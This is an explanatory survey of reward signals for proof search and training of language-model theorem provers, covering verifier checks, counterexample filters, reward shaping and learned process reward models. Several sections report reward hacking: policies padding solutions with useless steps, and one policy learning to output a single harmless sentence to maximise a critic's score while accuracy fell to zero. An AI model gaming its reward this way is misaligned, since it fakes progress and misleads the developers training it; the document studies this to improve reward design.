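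### Checking programs as the model writes them

Software verification needs both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that checks the program while the language model is still writing it. The search works with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

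From the selected node, the model writes one line of Dafny or one Coq command at a time until the verifier can accept or reject the text. In Dafny that can take several lines, because the verifier needs a complete unit such as a function. If the text passes, it becomes a new node with a value of +1. If it fails, the program discards it and records −1 for the node it came from. The program also records −1 if the text reaches a set length before the verifier can accept or reject it.

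Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this value is always optimistic. In their setting, the true value of a partial program is +1 if some continuation leads to a correct program and −1 if none does. A fragment that fails verification can't be part of a correct program, so its value of −1 is exact. A fragment that passes gets +1, the highest possible value, whether or not it can be completed correctly.

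Every surviving fragment therefore starts with the same score, and the search ranks nodes by how often their continuations fail. If three of four continuations from a node pass, its mean is 0.5. If only one passes, the mean is −0.5. The search moves towards nodes from which this particular model tends to write acceptable code, so the ranking depends as much on the model as on the program. Unlike in Bourbaki, a fragment's length does not raise its score.

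The test suite had 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six in Coq. A typical problem requires defining a type of arithmetic expressions, writing a function that removes additions of zero, and proving that the function preserves the meaning of every expression. Brandfonbrener and colleagues added a hidden check that relied on the requested lemma, to catch programs that proved the wrong property.

The VerMCTS experiments set the budget in tokens, which avoids the mismatch between budgets in the Bourbaki experiments. With 5,000 tokens, VerMCTS succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than whole-program sampling. This was a fourfold increase on the Dafny problems, while sampling solved none of the Coq problems within that budget.

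A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the intermediate checks. It used a tree search that had the model write each program to the end and used only the final verdict. This search did better than sampling but worse than VerMCTS. The two tree searches also grew their trees differently, since the one with complete programs gave each node exactly three children.

The evidence is still narrow. Brandfonbrener and colleagues wrote the 15 problems themselves, tuned the settings on one of them, and used a single model from 2023. The token budget doesn't count the verifier's running time. No method solved four of the problems within 5,000 tokens. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also list the lack of lookahead as a limitation, because a fragment can pass the verifier and still make the rest of the proof impossible.

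### Looking for counterexamples

Passing a check shows only that the checker has found no error so far. A counterexample is much more informative because it shows that the goal is false, so no tactic can prove it. A simple counterexample to the dead end p ∧ r makes p and q true and r false, so that all the assumptions hold but the goal does not.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal on seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. After each accepted step, two Isabelle tools look for counterexamples to the new proof state. QuickCheck tries random values, and Nitpick searches small finite models. A third tool tests whether the state is equivalent to one already in the tree. The search program discards false and duplicate states.

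It uses the checker's tools only to discard states, then ranks the remaining ones by the average log-probability that the policy gave to the steps leading to them. The ranking therefore uses neither a checker reward nor a separate critic.

On one theorem, about overflow in signed machine numbers, the policy proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicates, and 52.3% of the rest led to states with counterexamples. Only about 27% of the proposals passed both filters.

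That theorem seems to be unusual. Across the evaluation, the tools found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per theorem, and He and colleagues report that the filter did not directly raise the success rate. The whole system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer, Isabelle's main automatic prover, but most of that gain must come from parts other than the filter. Finding no counterexample is also weak evidence that the policy can prove a goal, since the goal can be false in ways that random values and small models miss, or true but too hard for the policy.

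Rewards based on depth may be misleading, because a search can go deep without finding a proof. He and colleagues examined 451 failed searches, and 72% had reached a depth of more than 30 accepted steps before the budget ran out.

### Gaps and helper lemmas in larger proofs

Recent work on verified software often gives the policy a whole Lean file in which "sorry" marks the gaps. Measuring progress by the number of gaps has the same problem as using the number of open goals. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, points out that the number can fall when the model closes a gap and rise when it adds a helper lemma that it has not proved yet. Adding the lemma may be more useful than closing the gap.

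Yao therefore let a language model choose which partial proof to extend, after reading reports from other models that had worked on it. This is a prompted critic working alongside the checker. On 423 verification tasks, with GPT-5.4 and 50 model calls per task, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Tree of partial proofs | 67.8% |
| Tree of complete working histories | 88.2% |
| One agent working without a tree | 95.0% |

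The first tree passed the partial proof and short reports to each new round of work, but discarded the library searches, error messages and failed attempts behind them. The new workers had to repeat much of that research. In the first round, they made 11.5 library searches per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 for the single agent over its first ten turns. A score computed from the partial proof alone also leaves out much of what the model has learned along the way.

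*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) lists further signs of progress in a file that Lean still rejects. The model may have closed some gaps, proved a valid helper lemma, or replaced a syntax error with a smaller unsolved goal. Fixed rules reject candidates that change the theorem or use forbidden shortcuts. A language model then uses the remaining signs to choose whether to repair the attempt, split it into smaller goals, or abandon it.

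With the same base model, Tan's full system solved 18 of 26 pilot tasks, compared with 12 for a simple loop that repaired errors. On a larger benchmark, it solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. The system combines the progress signals with decomposition, library search and an additional model that revises proofs, so these results don't show how much the signals contributed.

### The signals side by side

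In the small theorem, only the search for counterexamples immediately distinguishes the opening move "apply Or.inl" from the dead end "apply Or.inr". The novelty reward can steer the search away from the dead end later, as the policy runs out of new states there, and the pass-or-fail score can do so as attempts there keep failing.

| Signal | What it measures | After "apply Or.inl" | After "apply Or.inr" |
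|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted steps, as in Bourbaki | Length of the legal sequence so far | 1 | 1 |
| New proof state, as in RMaxTS | Unexplored states within the policy's reach | 1 on the first visit | 1 on the first visit |
| Open goals, as in rlCoP | Number of goals left, regardless of difficulty | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pass or fail so far, as in VerMCTS | Absence of errors up to this point | +1 | +1 |
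| Counterexamples, as in the seL4 search | Whether the goal is false | keep | discard |

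## Can valid but useless steps mislead the reward?

A step that Lean accepts is sound, meaning it follows the rules of the logic, but it may make no progress towards a complete proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained provers on Lean's verdicts for individual tactics, and one of their failed proofs shows how little progress sound steps can make.

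The theorem was the first problem of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. Given a function f from integers to integers that satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b, the prover has to show that f is either 0 everywhere or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. The model wrote out the nine special cases with a and b each equal to 0, 1 or 2, simplified them, and then called "omega", a tactic for linear arithmetic over the integers. Lean accepted every step before "omega", which produced the first error because it cannot reason about an unknown function.

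All nine facts are true, but they leave the values of f at most integers open. The proof needs a statement that covers every b. Using the equation once with a = 0 and b + 1 in place of b, and once with a = 1 and b unchanged, gives the same right-hand side both times. The left-hand sides must then be equal too, so

2 × (f(b + 1) − f(b)) = f(2) − f(0)

This means that f changes by the same amount at every step, and the rest is routine algebra.

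### Ten points against one

Suppose the model adds a tenth special case on one branch, while another branch contains only the decisive lemma. Each special case takes one tactic and the lemma takes four. The ranking depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Ten special cases | Decisive lemma | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per solved conjecture | 10 | 1 | special cases |
| The same, with a cap of 3 | 3 | 1 | special cases |
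| The same, with a cap of 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Share of proposed conjectures solved | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Solved conjectures per tactic | 1 | 0.25 | special cases |
| Conjectures that a later accepted step mentions | 10 | 1 | special cases |
| Conjectures that the complete proof depends on | 0 | 1 | lemma |

A cap limits the damage from padding but can't reverse the ranking. With a cap of 1, the score becomes a one-time milestone bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that, in general, such bonuses prevent an agent from collecting the reward repeatedly but can still change which course of action it prefers.

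Normalising the reward can make this problem worse. If the reward is the share of proposed conjectures that are solved, a policy can get a perfect score by proposing only conjectures it can prove immediately. Dividing the reward by the number of tactics penalises lemmas that are harder to prove.

Whether requiring later use excludes useless steps depends on what counts as use. In the failed olympiad proof, the model passed all nine special cases to the simplification tactics, so a later accepted step mentioned every one of them. Checking what the complete proof depends on gives the right ranking here, but this can be done only after the search ends, though it could still help in training. Even then, a model could prove a fact, derive a copy of it, derive another copy from that one, and finish the proof with the last copy, so that the proof depends on all of them.

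### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning has an older theory of when extra rewards are safe. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the program learned to ride in circles near the start.

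Klassen's simplified version has a short row of positions with a reward of 100 for reaching the end. Any other move gives a reward of -1, plus a bonus of 3 if it is toward the end. One move forward and one back add up to 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the end.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s' then earns

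bonus = γ × Φ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, with γ = 1 and a potential that rises by 3 per position, a move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward earned. Going back and forth costs 2, as it did without the bonus.

The reason it works is that the intermediate potentials cancel. Over three moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

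If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ₀. Every attempt from the same starting state gets that total, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

A plain count of accepted steps or solved conjectures breaks the rule at the last step. Suppose a complete proof earns 1, each solved conjecture earns 0.2, and γ is 1. Until the attempt ends, this is identical to a potential-based bonus with Φ equal to 0.2 times the number of solved conjectures. The potential-based version then takes the accumulated bonus back, while the plain count lets the model keep it:

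| Attempt | Total with a plain count | Total with a potential |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof with one conjecture | 1.2 | 1 |
| Complete proof with eleven conjectures | 3.2 | 1 |
| Ten special cases and no proof | 2.0 | 0 |

With the plain count, the failed attempt beats the short correct proof.

The designer also has to set the potential to 0 when an attempt runs out of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that otherwise a term γ^H × Φ remains after H steps, and its size depends on where the policy stopped. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 30 tactics, a failed attempt would keep about 74% of its final potential.

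The guarantee does not cover how fast an agent learns. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids in which a wall or a strip of lava had a single opening. On the lava grid, a potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference. When they instead rewarded every gain in potential without penalizing losses, none of the 20 agents learned the task. Some agents with the shortest-path potential also got stuck in loops on the wall grid.

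A conjecture count doesn't account for dead ends, just as straight-line distance doesn't account for walls. Counting subgoals does work in an example from Klassen's slides, a grid where the agent must collect numbered flags in order. The designer knows that there are four flags and that each is necessary. When a prover invents its own conjectures, the designer doesn't know how many the proof needs or whether each one is necessary. According to the slides, a good potential approximates the best achievable value of a state. For a proof with a 0-or-1 reward, that value is the chance of completing the proof, which the checker can't provide.

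### Why the guarantee does not carry over to tree search

A proof search needs one complete proof as soon as possible. With a 0-or-1 reward and no discount, every complete proof is equally good, so preserving the best policy does not answer the main question of which unfinished proof the search program should extend next.

In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed that when a planner stops at unfinished states, the bonuses along a path still cancel, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. All paths in a tree start at the same root, so adding the bonus is equivalent to scoring each leaf by its potential. If the potential is the number of solved conjectures, the ten special cases get 10 and the decisive lemma gets 1. The correction comes only when the search completes a proof, which is too late to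 guide it.

Averaging can also keep the program from returning to the lemma. Suppose the program has visited the lemma's branch once, with a value of 1, and the policy keeps adding special cases on the other branch. After ten visits, the special-case branch has received the values 1 to 10, with a mean of 5.5. Under the standard selection formula, the program returns to the lemma only if the exploration constant C is above about 4.3. After 100 visits the mean is 50.5, and C would have to be above about 26. Any fixed C eventually becomes too small, because the mean grows in proportion to the number of visits and the exploration term grows much more slowly. Capping or rescaling the reward would stop the growth, but the special cases could still rank first.

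Sorg and colleagues describe a related bias in this kind of search. The search's averages include the results of poor early choices, so they do not measure the value of the best continuation. Bourbaki's starting values enter such averages directly.

Wiewiora's 2003 paper *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that certain learners behave the same whether they receive the bonus or start with the potential as their estimate of each state's value. Later experience can correct a bad initial estimate. But in a search like Bourbaki's, the starting values are the only values until a proof appears, and each new node on a padded branch adds another inflated value.

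### What changes when the reward trains the model

A search that spends 100 of its 512 rounds on special cases loses about a fifth of its rounds for that theorem. Training on the same score could make the policy write more special cases on every later theorem.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found this problem in ordinary mathematical solutions. When they added a learned critic's step scores to the reward for a correct answer, the model learned to write many short, unnecessary steps, some containing only a single word or an emoji. It ended up less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers. Any positive reward per step creates the same incentive, even if it comes from a proof checker instead of a critic. One of their fixes subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at 0, so that extra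 steps cannot add to the total.

Kim and Yun's scores for Lean tactics have the same property. Their model writes a whole proof, and Lean reports which tactics contain errors. If the proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1.

They call the treatment of later tactics first-error propagation. It matters because Lean can continue past an error and accept later steps. In one failed proof by the starting model, an arithmetic tactic fails, and the proof ends with nine copies of "assumption", a tactic that looks for a matching fact. The copies come after a step meant to finish the proof, so they have nothing left to do. Without first-error propagation, harmless steps like these could earn the milder score.

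The training method compares four attempts at each theorem. It gives each attempt a weight based on how its result compares with the group's average, and a positive weight makes the attempt's tokens more likely in future. Kim and Yun add a second weight to the first token of each tactic, equal to the tactic's score minus the group's success rate. The first token usually names the tactic, so it largely decides what kind of step follows. Using the sample standard deviation to scale the results, the combined weights on these first tokens are:

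| Tactic | One of four attempts succeeds | No attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| In a successful proof | +2.25 | none |
| Before the first error in a failed proof | −0.80 | −0.05 |
| At or after the first error | −0.85 | −0.10 |

The model therefore earns nothing for any step in a failed proof, whether the step is useful or padding. If it had found the decisive lemma for the olympiad problem and then made a mistake, training would have discouraged the lemma almost as much as the mistake. The tactic scores matter most when all four attempts fail, because the success reward is then the same for all of them and the model can't learn from it.

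Successful proofs lack this protection, because a trivial tactic in one receives the same +2.25 reward as the decisive tactic. Kim and Yun report that average proof length stayed stable during training, so there is no sign that the model learned to pad its proofs with useless steps.

They trained STP, one of the models used with Bourbaki, on 10,000 examples. With 64 whole proofs per problem, the results were:

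| Training reward | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
| Outcome only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| Outcome and tactic scores | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |

Training on tactic scores alone did not improve the model's results on miniF2F. When trained on both tactic scores and the outcome reward, the model solved about three more of the 244 problems than with the outcome reward alone, a difference slightly under twice its expected standard deviation. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, scored 57.8% with the combined reward and 57.4% with the outcome reward alone, a difference of one problem.

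The last row of the table makes it unclear where the gain comes from. In that version, every tactic in a failed proof scores −0.1, so the score depends only on whether the whole proof succeeded, not on which steps Lean accepted. Yet it kept 0.8 of the 1.3 points gained on miniF2F. With 32 samples, it reached 57.7%, compared with 57.1% for the version with separate scores and 55.7% for the outcome reward alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. When Kim and Yun spread the tactic weight over all tokens instead, the score with 64 samples fell from 59.2% to 57.8%. Separate scores did help on ProofNet, but by fewer than two of the 186 problems.

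First-error propagation raised the miniF2F score by about one point. Kim and Yun also tried crediting each tactic with the rewards of later tactics, as standard reinforcement learning does. That version scored 57.5%, slightly lower than training with the outcome reward alone, and they describe its training as unstable.

Kim and Yun present their scores as a rough approximation of potential-based shaping, without claiming its guarantee. The connection is loose because their idealised potential rises with every accepted tactic until the first error, even if a tactic makes success less likely. In the small theorem from earlier sections, Lean accepts "apply Or.inr", and the chance of success drops to zero. They also show that the scores within any single proof are differences of some potential, which they calculate backwards from the end of that proof, but the same calculation would work for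 a plain count. It also allows the opening state to have a different potential in each proof, whereas the theorem requires one fixed value per state.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, made a similar choice for mathematics and programming without a proof assistant. A stronger language model finds the first mistake in each failed solution, and training favours the part before the mistake over the part after it. Their formula allows a positive bonus for the correct part, but they set the bonus to zero because it encouraged the model to write longer solutions.

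### Paying extra only for successful proofs

Another safeguard is to give side rewards only when the final result is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, recommends this after a run in which the total reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned to collect side rewards without getting more answers right.

In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward in Lean. Their model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries to correct it. A successful proof earned a basic reward plus an extra based on one of three measures, each tested in a separate experiment: the number of tactics, the average power of the tactics on a fixed scale, or the share of open goals that a tactic removed. Failed proofs received no extras. The starting model had solved 63.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 samples.

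| Training reward | miniF2F test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 68.4% | 167 |
| With tactic count | 69.2% | 169 |
| With automation level | 68.0% | 166 |
| With goal reduction | 67.2% | 164 |

The basic reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The extras changed the result by at most three problems, too few to show whether any of them helps or harms. Goal reduction also gives a necessary case split a score of 0 because the split increases the number of goals, a weakness it shares with the goal count in rlCoP.

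This experiment can't show whether rewarding accepted steps leads a prover to add valid but useless steps to failed proofs, because failed proofs received no extra reward. Kim and Yun's results can't show it either, because their scores for failed proofs were all negative.

The reward formula printed by Ji and colleagues would reward padding a correct proof. They describe fewer tactics as a sign of a more elegant proof, but the formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, with a weight of 1. Suppose a group contains two failures worth 0 and two correct proofs, one with 5 tactics and one with 30. If success is worth 1, the rewards are 0, 0, 6 and 31, with a mean of 9.25. The short correct proof falls below the mean, so training would make the model less likely to produce it. The code may have scaled the count or reversed its sign, since the model solved two more problems with this reward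 than without it.

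## Where do learned process reward models go wrong?

A reward for each step the proof checker accepts gives a useless special case as much credit as the decisive lemma. A process reward model, a learned critic that scores each step, could do better if it learned which steps are worth taking. But these models make mistakes, and a search or training run that relies on their scores tends to favor the steps they overrate.

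Nearly all the evidence comes from natural-language mathematics, where the policy writes its solution in prose and formulas. A program can compare the final answer with a known one, but nothing checks the steps. All the experiments on calibration and search use this setting, as do most of those on training, though one is on video editing. Only FormalRewardBench, a 2026 benchmark, uses formal proofs.

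### Two sources of labels

Training a process reward model requires solutions with a label on every step. People can supply the labels, as they did for about 800,000 steps in the widely used PRM800K dataset, but this is expensive and the right label is not always clear. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the boundaries between steps are often ambiguous, and that a step-by-step critic penalises a mistake even if the solution later corrects it. It is also unclear whether to call a step correct when it follows logically from an earlier mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the position of the first error.

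The policy can also supply the labels. It continues a partial solution several times, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the label. Nobody has to read the steps, but the label is noisy when there are few continuations. If the true success rate is 5%, eight continuations will all fail about two times in three, giving a workable step a label of zero.

Even with an exact success rate, a wrong step gets a good label if the policy usually recovers from it or reaches the right answer by luck, and a correct step gets a poor label if the remaining work is too hard for the policy. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found noise and missing labels in Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with automatic labels, and suspect that these problems weakened their own process reward model.

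Researchers use the name "process reward model" for critics trained on either human labels, which usually measure correctness, or sampled labels, which measure the chance of success. A critic that predicts correctness will probably give high scores to steps that are true but useless, such as the nine special cases in the failed olympiad proof. In Lean, the elaborator already checks whether a step is legal, so a critic helps only if it predicts success. Lean would also reject proofs that reach the right answer through a lucky error, but sampled labels would still be noisy and depend on the policy.

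### Whose chance of success?

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of a partial solution as

p = Pr(the policy eventually gives a correct answer | question, steps so far)

The correct score for a step depends by definition on the policy, but the critic's only inputs are the question and the steps, so its score can't be right for both a weak and a strong policy.

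To measure the error, Park and colleagues had six policies continue partial solutions many times and compared the success rates with the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model. They used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the harder 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME). The table gives the expected calibration error for three of the policies. This is the average gap between score and success rate across groups of predictions with similar scores, weighted by group size.

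| Policy | MATH500, original | MATH500, repaired | AIME, original | AIME, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The errors were mostly overestimates, which accounted for at least 96% of the total squared error on AIME for every policy. This may be partly because this critic learned to locate wrong steps rather than to predict success. A correct first step on a very hard problem should get a high score for correctness, even if the policy will almost certainly fail later. But a critic trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels also gave scores that were too high.

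The repair replaces the critic's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Park and colleagues trained it on success rates that they measured on 500 other problems. For a predicted quantile r, a measured success rate p and a quantile level β, the loss is

loss = β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The model therefore learns to give a low estimate, which the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time.

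The repaired errors in the table use the 50% quantile. The improvement on AIME is large, but Park and colleagues note that a critic can score well on this kind of measure by predicting the average every time. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems per attempt, so a critic that always predicted failure would also have an error of about 0.004.

Calibration matters most when a program uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

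N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

If each attempt has a p = 0.05 chance of success, the program needs 90 attempts to have a C = 0.99 chance of succeeding at least once. If the critic's estimate of p is 0.5 instead, the program makes 7 attempts, and its real chance of success is only 30%.

Park and colleagues tested this rule on MATH500 with C = 0.99 and a limit of 64 attempts. With the original critic, each of the six policies averaged 1.04 attempts per problem. The critic must have scored almost every question at 0.99 or higher before the policy had written anything, although the policies' success rates per attempt ranged from 23% to 80%. Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of the problems this way, compared with 47.6% when it used all 64 attempts. With the repaired critic, it solved 46.2% using 64% of the attempts. On AIME, the repaired critic saved less than 10% of the attempts because nearly all the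 problems were hard for these policies.

### How an overestimate removes the right branch

A learned process reward model can reverse the ranking of branches if it overestimates some more than others, though overestimating all of them equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Uneven errors can easily arise when the training labels come from a different policy than the one used in the search.

Suppose a strong policy supplied the labels and a weaker one is searching. Branch A leads to a long but routine calculation, while branch B leads to a short argument that needs a clever substitution the weaker policy rarely finds.

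| Branch | Critic's score, correct for the strong policy | Weaker policy's true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Beam search extends several partial solutions in parallel, keeps those with the highest scores after each step and permanently discards the rest. If it keeps only one branch here, it keeps B. With eight further attempts, the weaker policy would succeed about 94% of the time from A but only 34% from B. The critic overestimates both branches, but it wrongly ranks B above A because it overestimates B by 0.50 and A by only 0.10.

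Monte Carlo tree search never deletes node A, so it can return to it. But if every new node's value comes from the same critic, node B's average value may stay high no matter how often the policy fails.

### More candidates, more errors to select

Yu and colleagues compared guided search with repeated sampling as the number of solutions grew. Their beam search kept b partial solutions and generated eight candidate next steps for each, while repeated sampling generated b independent solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. They note that coverage is the relevant measure in theorem proving because a checker can pick out the correct proof.

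The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter policies on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH500. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead at one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points behind. On MATH500, it ended nearly 30 points behind.

The gap also depended on difficulty. The table below shows the differences in coverage on MATH500 for one of the policies, DeepSeekMath 7B, and includes searches guided by a value model. A positive number means that search did better.

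| Difficulty level | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |

In this comparison, beam search writes eight candidates per step for each solution it keeps, while repeated sampling writes one. Beam search's early lead is therefore partly due to extra computation, and its later deficit would be larger if both methods used the same amount.

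A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a good one, but also a bad one that the critic greatly overrates. Suppose one candidate in 100 is bad but scores above every good one, and the search keeps only the top candidate. The search then keeps a bad candidate about 8% of the time with 8 candidates, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Independent samples don't have this problem because no critic can discard them.

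Yu and colleagues found this pattern in their searches. They had the policy complete each candidate 4 or 16 times and counted the candidate as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the value model had at some point discarded every valid candidate. When they sampled more candidates at the first step, up to 256, more problems had a valid one, but the value model's selections improved little or got worse.

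Yu and colleagues also tried choosing candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. On MATH500, the weakest preference worked best and kept a valid candidate 6.1 points more often than always taking the top scores. At that setting, a candidate scored 1 was only about 10% more likely to be chosen than one scored 0, so almost random choice did better than following the critic's ranking. They did not test larger critics or more training data, either of which might reduce the problem.

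Wang and colleagues found a similar decline with a process reward model trained on human labels. When it chose the next step for a 72-billion-parameter policy, accuracy fell from 70.0% with 2 candidates per step to 57.7% with 24. A critic that also learned from pairs of consecutive steps improved from 72.2% to 80.0%. But more candidates don't always make a process reward model's results worse. In another of their experiments, one trained on sampled labels improved from 23.3% with 2 candidates to 70.0% with 512.

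Gadetsky and colleagues found that guided search helped a small policy but made the results worse for larger ones. With 256 solutions per problem, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B by 6.9 points over choosing the most common answer.

They also compared ten process reward models at choosing the best of eight complete solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% accuracy across three benchmarks. Choosing a correct solution whenever one of the eight was correct would have reached 69.1%. In formal proof, Lean can make that choice by checking each candidate, without a learned critic.

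### What happens when a policy trains on the scores

Training changes the policy to raise its score, so its new solutions can expose errors in the critic that its original ones never would have. For example, Gao and colleagues' model learned to write many short, unnecessary steps.

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, tried process reward models early on and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists their reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking and that retraining the critic adds work.

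The developers of DeepSeek-R1 also gave up on tree search, partly because the value model needed to guide it was hard to train. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that it is difficult to predict success from an unfinished answer because, in long reasoning, the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. The developers used rule-based rewards instead, and left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they could not easily determine whether a proof was correct.

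Lean removes some of these obstacles, because tactics are well-defined steps and Lean checks both the steps and the finished proof. But a policy could still exploit a learned critic's errors.

How the training method combines the step scores also matters. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three policies with a process reward model. When they used the usual sum of future scores, training collapsed almost immediately. The reward model gave high scores to the opening steps, where the policy planned its solution, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. When they used the lowest future score instead, the policies performed about as well as policies trained on correct answers, after only 30% as many training steps.

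A small example shows what the minimum fixes. Suppose each planning step scores 0.9 and a wrong solution step scores −0.5:

| Response | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Three planning steps and a wrong solution step | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Three planning steps only | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| One planning step only | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding planning steps no longer raises it, but leaving out a risky step still can. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies that wrote only one step or none at all. They got their best model by adding a reward for correct final answers, which an empty response can't get, on about 10% of the problems.

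Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only the scores of a process reward model. When the reward for a solution was its lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematical mistake.

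When trained with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, rephrasing lowered the average score from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy, so the evidence of reward hacking is the rise in score without a matching rise in accuracy, not the low accuracy itself.

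The strongest positive results from 2026 are those of Gadetsky and colleagues. They trained a critic, uPRM, without human labels or known answers. A general language model estimated how plausible each possible position of the first error was, judging several solutions together, and uPRM learned to choose the most plausible positions. They then used uPRM as the only reward for three policies. For comparison, they trained the same kind of critic on human labels. The figures are average accuracies on three benchmarks, calculated from their results:

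| Policy | Reward for correct answers | uPRM | Critic trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | 45.8%, measured before reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | not measured because of rapid reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6%, measured before reward hacking | not measured because of rapid reward hacking |

Training on a learned critic doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Two of the three policies trained on uPRM showed no sign of it and did better than when rewarded for correct answers. The third hacked uPRM, and all three belong to the same model family. Gadetsky and colleagues can't fully explain why uPRM is more robust. They note that it may be worse than the best supervised critics at locating errors, so a critic's accuracy at locating errors doesn't show how safe it is to train on.

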